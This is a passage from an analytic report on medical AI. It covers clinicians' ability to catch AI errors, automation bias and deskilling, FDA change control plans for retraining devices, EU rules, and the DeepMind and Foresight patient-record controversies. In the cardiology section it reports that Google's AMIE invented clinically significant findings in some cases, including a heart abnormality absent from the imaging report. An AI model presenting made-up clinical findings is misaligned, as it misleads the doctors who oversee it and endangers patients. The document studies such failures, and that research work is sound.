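Later trials used stronger models and more realistic tasks. The largest of those with chatbots is a randomised study of 101 US generalist doctors, which the researchers later added to *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025). The cases came from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Each doctor wrote plans for six patients, two without AI, two with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked.

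The doctors wrote better plans with access to AI but still scored below the leading models working alone. They often left out good recommendations GPT-5.4 had given them. On average, they exchanged only 1.8 messages with it per case.

Wu and colleagues also tested the AI systems by themselves. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases had the potential for severe harm, and more than 80% of severe errors were omissions, such as failing to suggest a vital test. This makes human oversight harder, because a doctor may spot a dangerous drug on the screen but will only notice a missing test if they think of it themselves.

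In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE, an experimental medical system from Google, which employs several of the researchers. Nine general cardiologists assessed the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two of them assessed each patient's records, one with AMIE and one without. Specialists who did not know which assessments had been made with AMIE found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of those made with it and 24.3% of those made without it. Important content was missing from 17.8% of the assessments made with AMIE and 37.4% of the others.

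The cardiologists reported that AMIE had made up something likely to be clinically significant in 6.5% of cases, a figure that excludes any inventions they missed. In one of these cases, AMIE described an abnormality of the heart muscle that was not in the imaging report, then withdrew it when the cardiologist questioned it.

A study with simulated patients gives a better idea of how much wrong advice changes a doctor's mind. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors conducted 260 spoken consultations with virtual patients. An AI listened to every conversation, but the doctors saw its suggestions in about half of them. They included the correct diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time with the suggestions and 62.3% of the time without them.

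When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see the suggestion and 38.8% of the time if it was hidden. Doctors make many of the same mistakes as the AI even without seeing its suggestion. Only the 17-point difference could be due to automation bias, and in a study this small it could also be due to chance. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the AI.

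The same pattern appears in a larger trial of pathologists, who diagnosed lung tissue samples with and without an AI's prediction. According to *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. The pathologists gave the right diagnosis in only 26 of those 120 (22%). In 93, they gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI.

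In 81 of those 93 readings, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. In the other 12, the pathologist gave up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one. Another 477 readings went from wrong without the AI to right with it. Although these pathologists were poor at catching the AI's errors, they made far fewer mistakes with it than without it.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from MASAI, a trial in Sweden's breast screening programme, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial, an AI assessed each mammogram first and sent it to one or two radiologists, depending on the risk. It also marked suspicious areas for them.

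*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard screening. The main measure was interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before a woman's next screening or within two years of her last one.

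| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found a larger share of cancers without more false alarms, and it reduced radiologists' workload. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports a 12% reduction in interval cancers, which is the best estimate, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers showed, as they had set out to, that AI was not much worse than standard reading.

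MASAI is more relevant to practice than the experiments with planted errors, because the patients were real and the researchers followed them for long enough to count missed cancers. But it compared two complete ways of working, so we can't tell from it how often the radiologists caught the AI's mistakes. The AI may have helped mainly by directing the second radiologist's attention to the mammograms that most needed it.

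### When the AI interviews the patient

Another design has the AI interview the patient and leaves the decision to a doctor. In 2025, Google researchers tested a version of AMIE that took histories from actors playing patients and drafted a diagnosis and plan. It could not give the patient any medical advice until a primary care doctor had reviewed the draft. In 60 simulated cases, the final decisions were better than when human clinicians took the history under the same restrictions.

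This arrangement guarantees that a doctor approves the result, but it also makes some errors harder to catch. Doctors who read a summary, as in the first phase of Utah's trial, know only what the AI asked and wrote down. They may miss a patient's hesitation before denying chest pain, which they might have noticed if they had taken the history themselves. The 91% agreement rate in that phase doesn't measure how many errors the doctors would catch, because nobody planted any.

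### What the catch rate means for 1,000 patients

Suppose an AI gives an answer for each of 1,000 patients and is wrong about 50 of them. Doctors review every answer and correct the errors they catch. If they catch 80% of the errors, 10 reach patients. If they catch 20%, which is close to the pathologists' rate, 40 reach patients.

Reviewers can also spoil a correct answer by overriding it. The AI is right about 950 patients, so if doctors wrongly override 2% of those answers, they add 19 new errors. At 4%, they add 38. The total number of patients with a wrong answer is then:

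| | No correct answers overridden | 2% overridden | 4% overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors catch 80% of errors | 10 | 29 | 48 |
| Doctors catch 20% of errors | 40 | 59 | 78 |

Without any review, 50 patients would have a wrong answer. A doctor who catches 20% of the errors but overrides 2% of the correct answers slightly increases that number. Even catching 80% of the errors barely reduces it if the doctor also overrides 4% of the correct answers.

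In general, if the AI's error rate is *e*, the reviewer catches a share *c* of the errors and spoils a share *s* of the correct answers, review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *s*

When *e* is 5%, the catch rate must be more than 19 times the rate of spoiled answers. The condition becomes stricter as the AI improves. If the AI were wrong about only 5 of the 1,000 patients, a doctor who caught four of those errors would have to spoil fewer than four of the 995 correct answers.

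The calculation gives all errors equal weight, although some are more serious than others. If a doctor wrongly overrides an AI that has cleared a chest X-ray, the patient has an unnecessary CT scan, which is much less serious than a missed cancer. A hospital may reasonably accept several unnecessary scans to prevent one missed cancer.

### What changes the catch rate

Experience usually helps doctors catch AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans. They read each scan with and without an AI's markings, some of which were false alarms. On the scans with false alarms, inexperienced readers saw nothing suspicious in 63% of readings without the AI but in only 23% with it. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63% both times. Each figure comes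 from only 30 readings, however, and in Dratsch's larger experiment even the most experienced radiologists were vulnerable to AI errors.

The effect of workload is unclear. Wu and colleagues argue, plausibly, that time pressure and mental load undermine a doctor's oversight. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes an experiment in which pathologists estimated how much of a sample was tumour. AI advice that matched a pathologist's own wrong estimate reinforced the mistake, but time pressure weakened this effect. Pathologists in a hurry may have paid less attention to the AI.

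The difficulty of checking an answer may matter more. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. A doctor can check a dose of apixaban against three numbers in the prescribing information, but checking a predicted probability of sepsis could mean reviewing the patient's whole record.

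Many people suggest that doctors should form their own opinion before they see the AI's. *From Tool to Teammate* tested both orders in a randomised trial with a version of GPT-4 customised for collaboration. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors did better than with conventional resources whether the AI gave its opinion first or second, but neither order clearly beat the AI alone. Deciding first stops the AI from shaping the doctor's initial view, but if the AI then agrees with a mistaken doctor, it can entrench the mistake, as it did with the pathologists. Deciding first also saves less time, since the doctor must do all the work before seeing the AI's answer.

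Explanations have been disappointing as a way to help doctors catch AI errors. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and pictures showing the basis for the advice did not solve the problem. In another study, explanations that contained errors still made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis. This is a weakness in the US exemption for software that explains its recommendations.

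Displaying the AI's confidence looks more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in three of the recommendations. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a score and a red, amber or green light. Three language models from different families produced these ratings. Doctors who saw the ratings scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

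Hospitals could add such a warning cheaply, but it may work less well outside the trial. The researchers had inserted the errors, so other language models had a good chance of detecting them. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, other models may make the same one and show a green light. A false green light could be worse than no light, because it would give the doctor another reason to trust a wrong answer.

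The experiments may also overestimate how alert doctors will be in practice, because the AI was wrong in 30% to 50% of the test cases. A doctor who has seen 500 correct answers in a row has much less reason to examine the next one. A hospital could measure how often its own doctors catch errors by occasionally adding a known error to practice cases, as long as no real patient's care depended on it.

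### Loss of skill

Doctors may also become worse at catching errors if they lose their own skills through long reliance on AI. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a US survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about this.

The most widely cited evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, but still did some colonoscopies without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors, who had an average of 28 years' experience, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews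 these results.

The fall is worrying, but something other than lost skill may have caused it. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the periods before and after the AI arrived, and Zhou notes that they did not report how long doctors spent examining the bowel. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to highlight something, a bad habit that would be easier to reverse.

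A prospective Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted colonoscopies that found a growth of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
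| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their detection rate was still higher afterwards than before, but this seems to reflect which doctors did most of the later colonoscopies, because the difference almost vanished once the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed, but the trial could have missed a modest loss of skill, since their odds of finding a growth might have fallen by as much as 24%. A loss as large as the one in the Polish study, where the adjusted odds fell by 31%, looks unlikely, although the two studies counted different growths and used different AI products.

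Neither study shows what happens to doctors who learn with AI from the start. Even the inexperienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. A trainee who has always had AI help might never develop the skill needed to check it.

Hospital leaders disagree about how much it matters if AI makes doctors less skilled. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Eric Poon of Duke Health on what happens when the technology fails: "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable." Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, recalls worrying that surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. He thinks better technology later made that skill much less necessary. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a doctor who must check an AI's diagnosis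 needs to be able to make one, and surgeons don't have to check a robot's work in this way.

According to Dyrda (2026), in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*, Banner Health, a US hospital system, scrutinises every AI tool before trainees may use it. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a curriculum on the safe use of AI. Zhou's unit at Stanford monitors each doctor's detection rate and examination time and helps those with low rates to improve. The Stanford programme was not designed for AI, but it would detect a loss of skill from any cause, provided that doctors did some colonoscopies without AI. Regular sessions without AI would also give doctors practice, but some patients would miss the benefit of the AI. That is hard to justify if the AI finds substantially more disease. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas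 in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without, although a trial at Stanford found no benefit.

### When the AI is better than its reviewer

When doctors overrule an AI that is more accurate than they are, they may introduce more errors than they fix. The published counts from the pathology trial imply that the pathologists were right in about 83% of readings without AI and 91% with it, while the AI's predictions were right in 98%. The pathologists corrected 26 of the AI's mistakes but gave a wrong diagnosis in about 366 readings where the AI was right. Accepting every prediction would have produced far fewer errors on those samples.

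The pattern extends beyond medicine. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and people working with AI. On average, people working with AI did moderately better than people alone but slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone, especially on decision-making tasks.

Defenders of human review reply that such tests favour the AI, because someone has already gathered and written down the relevant facts. In the cardiology trial, AMIE had no access to the test dates and concluded that two measurements of a patient's heart function conflicted and that one must be wrong. The cardiologists checked the chart and found that both were right, because the patient had received treatment between them. An AI with access to the full record might not have made this mistake, but doctors often know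 things that nobody has recorded.

Doctors and AI also tend to make different mistakes, so combining them better could beat both. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the doctors had added every recommendation GPT-5.4 gave them to their own plans, they would have beaten both their actual scores and the AI's. This supports keeping doctors involved, but in a different role from the one most rules give them. These doctors would have done better by accepting more of the AI's advice and adding what it had missed.

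Doctors could also focus their checking where it is most useful. MASAI used AI to select which mammograms needed a second radiologist, and at least one radiologist still read each of them. For some tasks, another AI could do the first check. Wu and colleagues found that having one model review another's advice could reduce potential harm, particularly when the models came from different companies and a strong one did the final review. Doctors could then concentrate on cases where the models disagreed, although nobody would catch an error that the models shared.

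According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, two doctors who worked on Goh's trial, accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis. But they argue that a doctor must still weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk of a treatment and answer for the outcome, however accurate the AI becomes.

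This is a good argument for leaving treatment decisions with a doctor and the patient. Two patients with the same cancer may reasonably choose different treatments, and a more accurate diagnosis doesn't determine how much risk each should accept. It is a weaker argument for having a doctor recheck every scan. If the recheck makes the diagnosis less accurate, the patient has someone to hold responsible but is also more likely to be misdiagnosed.

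## US rules for retraining a device after approval

The maker of an AI device can retrain it and release the new version without another FDA application only if the agency has authorised the change in advance. The maker describes the change, and the tests the new version must pass, in a "predetermined change control plan". These plans are a compromise between makers, who want to update their models as medicine changes, and regulators, who want to know which model doctors are using.

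### Why makers want to retrain

The main reason to retrain a device is drift, and *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every model has an expiry date. Drift sometimes occurs because the definition of a disease changes, as it did for sepsis in 2016. According to *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, models trained on the old definition performed erratically when tested against the new one.

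Even a change in paperwork can cause drift. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found that the probabilities from models of delirium and sepsis became less reliable over time. The researchers suspect this happened because hospitals changed how they assigned diagnosis codes, which the study used to decide who had each condition.

Retraining can help, though the gains in recent studies are modest. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* examined a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a hospital bed. The researchers trained it on data from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on the next six years. Its average accuracy was 83.0% without retraining, 85.9% with retraining every six months and 85.7% with retraining every three. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency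 Department Admission Prediction Model* reported a similar study in a children's emergency department. The average gap between predicted and actual admission rates was 5.2 percentage points without retraining and 3.1 with weekly retraining.

Makers also retrain to support new scanners, or to serve patients who were too rare in the original data.

### Why regulators have preferred locked models

A regulator that authorises a locked model knows that doctors will use the version it reviewed. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* points out that a model that keeps learning could diverge from that version. The original test results would then no longer describe the model in use.

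A locked model's accuracy can still fall, and the FDA may not find out. *AEGIS* explains that the agency's database of harm reports cannot capture a gradual decline because a decline is not a reportable event. The paper reports that more than 1,500 AI devices had been authorised by June 2026 and describes them as generally locked.

Without a change control plan, a device maker must usually file a new application for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, as the maker of IDx-DR did. The FDA proposed these plans in 2019, and Congress gave them a legal basis in December 2022. The plans are optional, as officials stressed in a webinar on the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025).

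### What goes into a plan

The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). It replaced a December 2024 version and recommends the same three parts for a plan: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making them and an assessment of their impact.

According to the 2024 text, the description should list a few specific changes that the maker can test. It should also state how often the maker expects to update the device.

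The protocol explains how the maker will carry out each change. It covers:

- Data: where new cases will come from, how experts will establish the right answer for each, and how the maker will keep test cases away from its developers.
- Retraining: which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or signs of drift.
- Testing: the measures of performance, the pass marks and the statistical methods.
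- Release: how the maker will install the update, inform users and watch for problems.

The tests should compare the new version with both the original and the most recent one. Otherwise a device could get slightly worse with every update and still pass.

In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, then considers how the changes interact and what their combined effect would be. Two changes that are harmless on their own might be unsafe together, for example if both make the model less likely to flag the same patients.

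The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it finds problems that the maker cannot resolve, it may authorise the device without the plan. The maker may not release a new version that fails its tests, unless it can trace the failure to something outside the plan and test again. A maker that departs from its plan risks selling the device illegally, and the FDA could seize the product or seek a court order.

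### Which changes qualify

A plan can cover better performance, new sources of the same kind of data, and sometimes use in a particular group of patients within the population the FDA originally authorised. It cannot give the device a new purpose. The FDA's invented examples show where the line falls:

| Device | The plan covers | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable | Retraining to reduce false alarms | Predicting instability before it starts |
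| Skin-lesion software for primary care | More smartphones with adequate cameras | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
| X-ray software that checks feeding tubes | Higher sensitivity and more X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs |

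The ventilator example is the strictest because the maker needs a new application even though it makes the change it planned. This is reasonable, since makers who could replace the reference standard after collecting the data could choose one that made the new version look good.

### What users learn about an update

Doctors who use a model for long enough may learn where it tends to fail, and an update can make that knowledge outdated. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) simulated updates with data from two US academic centres and found that a model could miss alerts after gaining new data, mainly laboratory results. The study did not show that patients would have been harmed.

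The FDA recommends that the label state that the device has a plan and that updates may change its performance. After an update, the maker should describe what changed, the data behind the change and how well the device now performs. The label should not mention improvements that the user's version does not yet have. The FDA also asks makers whether users will be able to decline an update, but does not require makers to allow this.

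If a device must carry a unique identifier, each new version needs a new identifier, so that a hospital can tell which version produced a result. The predetermined change control plan also has a version number, which the FDA cites when it authorises the device. If the maker later files a new application, it should summarise the updates it has made under the plan, although the FDA does not intend to review them again.

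Many US devices reach the market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a plan for later changes, the new device's maker must compare it with the version that the FDA reviewed. Other companies therefore can't rely on changes that the agency has never examined.

### One update for everyone, or one for each hospital

A plan must state whether every customer will get the same update. A global update is easier to test and track, because there is only one new version. A local update adapts the model to one hospital's patients or equipment, as in the ventilator example, where only some sites get the retrained model. The adapted model may suit those patients better, but a small hospital may not have enough cases to show that its version is safe. The FDA wants makers to explain which local conditions justify a separate version.

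The plan must also state whether people or software will make the changes. In a planned release, the company retrains the model, checks the results and decides whether to release it. The model in use stays locked between releases. In continuous learning, software changes the model automatically as new data arrive, so a bad change could affect patients before anyone reviews it.

The FDA's guidance allows both global and local updates, whether manual or automatic, but the agency is more cautious about automatic ones. *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices*, an FDA presentation (Paulsen, 2024), lists what the agency would probably consider, including limits on how far the model may change and monitoring across sites. Healthcare Dive reported in late 2024 that the FDA had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device.

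### A chest X-ray model and a new scanner

Suppose a company sells software that checks chest X-rays for collapsed lungs and moves suspected cases up the radiologist's list. The company wants to support a new scanner whose images look slightly different. Its plan allows it to retrain the model on images from that scanner.

The company first sets aside a fixed test set of 2,000 X-rays, half from the new scanner. All 2,000 come from hospitals that supplied no training images, and 400 show a collapsed lung. The plan requires a sensitivity of at least 90% and a specificity of at least 88%. Sensitivity also must not fall by more than 5 percentage points for any scanner type, sex or age group.

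| | Current version | Retrained version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all 400 cases | 88.0% | 91.5% | Pass |
| Specificity, 1,600 X-rays without a collapsed lung | 90.0% | 89.0% | Pass |
| Sensitivity, new scanner (200 cases) | 84.0% | 92.0% | Pass |
| Sensitivity, older scanners (200 cases) | 92.0% | 91.0% | Pass |
| Sensitivity, patients aged 75 or over (80 cases) | 90.0% | 82.5% | Fail |

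This version finds 14 more collapsed lungs in total, but the company is not allowed to release it. The fall among older patients amounts to six cases and could be due to chance, but a company that could decide afterwards which failures mattered would be tempted to excuse all of them. The company would do better to include more older patients in the test set from the start.

If the plan allows another attempt, the company could add X-rays of older patients to the training data. It should not keep testing new versions on the same 2,000 X-rays, because eventually one would pass by luck. The FDA asks makers how they will prevent this, and one answer is to keep a second test set in reserve.

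Suppose the next version passes. Under its plan, the company will withdraw the update if the software flags fewer than 85 of the last 100 collapsed lungs that radiologists have confirmed. Hospitals would then return to the previous version, which was never good enough on the new scanner's images, so they would have to stop using the software with that scanner. The FDA asks makers whether they will have such a rule but leaves the details to them.

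### How makers use the plans

Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found a higher share among devices from 2024, with plans for 28 of 168 (16.7%). More than half of those 28 were for radiology.

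Dabek and colleagues also found that 90% of the plans listed the planned changes, but only 72% included all four elements the researchers looked for: the list, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way to notify users. Among plans with a notification method, 70% used the label or instructions, and only 33% included a message in the software itself, which a radiologist is much more likely to see than a revised manual.

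The researchers call the low numbers a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers have not been identified. One likely reason is that a maker must know what it wants to change before the device goes on sale. A plan also takes work to prepare, and the maker may never use it.

A recent update to Fibresolve shows what a plan can require. In 2024 the FDA authorised this software, which analyses CT scans, to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a second version, which uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity as well as CT scans. Several of the researchers work for the maker, IMVARIA.

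Both versions were tested on the same 300 patients, none of whom had contributed training data. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% in the original to 44.6% in the update, and specificity rose from 86.6% to 88.0%. Both differences could be due to chance, but the company only had to show that the new version was not much worse. The plan required sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%, and the statistical test had to rule out a fall of 10 percentage points or more in either.

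A 30% minimum would be far too low for a screening test, but it is easier to defend for software meant to help confirm the disease before doctors resort to a biopsy, because false positives matter more there. The 10-point margin is harder to defend because a version somewhat worse than the original could have passed. Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison fair, but the scans date from 2005 to 2018, so the results don't show how either version performs on the newest scanners.

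### When preventing harm spoils the data

Retraining is also a problem when a model predicts harm that doctors can prevent. If doctors act on a warning and the patient stays well, the record shows no harm, so retraining on that record treats the warning as a false alarm.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 hospital patients would deteriorate without extra treatment. The model flags 150 patients, including 80 of those 100. Doctors treat everyone it flags and prevent 60 of the 80 deteriorations.

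| | If nobody acted on the warnings | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 of 150 (53%) | 20 of 150 (13%) |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 of 850 (2%) | 20 of 850 (2%) |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 50% |

The model has helped to prevent 60 deteriorations, yet its measured sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 50%. In general, if the true risk in the flagged group is *r*, doctors treat a share *a* of those who would deteriorate, and treatment works for a share *b* of the patients treated, the recorded risk is

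*r* × (1 − *a* × *b*)

Here *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.75, so the recorded risk is a quarter of the true risk. The model appears to perform worse as the treatment becomes more effective.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* simulated this effect with a published model that uses patients' electronic records. The researchers varied how often a warning led to treatment and how often treatment prevented the harm. As both rates approached 100%, two standard measures of the model's accuracy fell significantly, although its predictive ability had not changed. They warn that a hospital could then update or abandon a model that works. A change control plan could make this mistake more likely if a fall in measured accuracy automatically triggers retraining.

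After retraining, the model in the example would greatly underestimate the risk to the flagged patients. Doctors might then stop treating them, and patients would start deteriorating again. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) calls this kind of update "naive model replacement" and warns that it is especially hazardous when repeated. Successive versions could alternate between flagging and ignoring the same patients.

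The opposite error is also possible. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts death. If doctors do less for a patient because of its prediction and the patient dies, the death will seem to confirm the prediction.

Devices that read images are less vulnerable, because a collapsed lung is visible on an X-ray whether or not anyone treats it later. But radiologists sometimes repeat an AI's mistakes. If the company uses their reports as the correct answers for retraining, the next version will learn those mistakes.

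One remedy is a hold-out set, a group of patients whose doctors don't see the model's scores. Their records show what happens without the model, so developers can safely train on them. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that safe updating needs recent data of this kind. But withholding the scores can harm many patients. In the example, a hold-out set of 1,000 patients would suffer 60 deteriorations that the warnings could have prevented. Hospitals that have not yet bought the model could provide similar data without withholding anything, as long as their patients and treatments are comparable.

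Another approach is to record which patients received treatment and estimate what would have happened without it. No patient has to go without the warnings, but the estimate may be wrong if doctors had unrecorded reasons for treating a patient. In its 2024 guidance, the FDA asks makers whether retraining could introduce bias but does not discuss this problem specifically.

### Planned changes under EU law

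Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system normally needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial if the maker determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. The FDA's plans serve the same purpose, but the FDA has explained in much more detail what a maker should submit. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how precisely the maker must define the changes.

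EU device law and the AI Act have separate tests for significant changes. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6*, a summary of official guidance, explains that the two tests do not automatically match. A maker could therefore plan a change that the AI Act allows and still need a new assessment under device law. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) say in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* that the cost of reassessment often leads makers to sell models that never change.

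The Commission's bill to reform device law would add change control plans. This could matter more than the AI Act's rule, which the same bill might remove for medical devices before the rule takes effect. Freyer and colleagues welcome the plans but doubt that they will help the most adaptable systems, because nobody can list in advance everything that such a system might learn. This limitation also protects patients, because a regulator can't judge the safety of a change that the maker can't describe.

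### A plan does not supply the data

An authorised plan lets a company change its device but doesn't give the company a right to patients' records. The FDA asks makers whether their data collection complies with the rules that protect people in research, but hospitals and companies must also follow privacy law. The company in the X-ray example could have a plan for the new scanner and still be unable to retrain if no hospital can lawfully give it the images.

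## English patient records used to build AI: DeepMind and Foresight

Two large English projects were challenged over their permission to use patient records, although neither is known to have leaked any. In 2015 a London hospital trust gave Google's AI company DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients so it could test an app. The regulator later found the trust had broken data protection law. In May 2025 researchers announced Foresight, a model they were training on the records of about 57 million people to predict what will happen to a patient next. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, paused the work within weeks because family doctors (GPs) objected.

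### A kidney app and 1.6 million records

DeepMind built an app called Streams for the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust. It warned doctors when blood tests suggested acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that can be fatal. Streams applied a standard NHS formula to the test results and used no machine learning, so the dispute over DeepMind's access to patient records was not about training a model. The project is still the best-known British case of a hospital giving identifiable records to an AI company.

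The trust sent DeepMind far more than kidney tests. The data went back five years and could reveal HIV infections, drug overdoses and abortions. The trust regarded the transfer as part of patients' direct care, for which British doctors can usually assume consent. Fiona Caldicott, who then advised the health service on confidentiality as National Data Guardian, disagreed. She pointed out that DeepMind had received the records to test the app, which nobody was yet using to treat patients.

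In July 2017, after a year-long investigation, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) ruled that the deal "failed to comply with data protection law", according to The Verge's *Google’s DeepMind and UK hospitals made illegal deal for health data*. The ICO found that patients would not have expected the trust to use their records this way and that the trust had not told them enough about it. It was also not persuaded that a safety test needed 1.6 million records. An app in daily use may need the record of anyone who could arrive at the hospital, but developers can usually test it on a sample of records or on invented ones.

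The ICO held the trust responsible because it was the "data controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. DeepMind was only a processor acting on the trust's instructions. The ICO did not fine the trust and let it keep using Streams, but required it to assess the privacy risks and commission an outside audit.

Andrew Prismall, a former patient, then sued Google and DeepMind for misuse of private information on behalf of everyone whose records the trust had sent. The High Court struck out the claim in May 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in December 2024. In this kind of group claim, every member must have the same interest, so the judges considered the weakest case any member could bring. Someone whose record showed only a trivial hospital visit, or who had already spoken publicly about an illness, might have no claim. The courts did not decide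 that the transfer was lawful. An individual claim for a modest loss would rarely be worth the legal costs, so patients have little chance of compensation when a hospital shares records unlawfully on this scale.

### How Foresight predicts the next event

Foresight began as a smaller model. *Foresight* (2022) describes a version trained on hospital records. The researchers tested it at hospitals covering both physical and mental health, and five clinicians tested it on simulated patients.

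Researchers from University College London and King's College London built the national version of Foresight inside NHS England's secure data environment, a controlled system where approved researchers can analyse records but can take out only checked results. They used Llama 2, an open model from Meta, but Meta had no access to the patient data, according to *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* (Ball, 2025).

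NHS England compares Foresight to an auto-complete function for medical timelines. The researchers turn each diagnosis, operation or prescription in a patient's record into a code and put the codes in order. Their poster, *Foresight-SDE*, gives the model's vocabulary as about 40,000 codes. During training, the model sees the first part of a timeline and assigns a probability to every code that could come next. Software then adjusts the model's parameters to make the code that actually came next more probable, and repeats this for billions of events.

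Suppose a 62-year-old man has diabetes, takes metformin and has just had Covid. The model might give a 5% probability that the next event in his record is a hospital admission. To estimate his risk of a heart attack within a year, researchers can have the model add events one at a time until a simulated year has passed. If they do this 1,000 times and 30 of the simulated years include a heart attack, his estimated risk is 3%.

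Descriptions of the dataset give different sizes, perhaps because the dataset changed during the project. *UK AI 2025* (2025), a set of the researchers' slides, lists eight datasets with about 8 billion events from 57 million people. The poster gives 13 billion events from 51 million people. Becaris Publishing reports more than 10 billion events, dating from November 2018 to December 2023.

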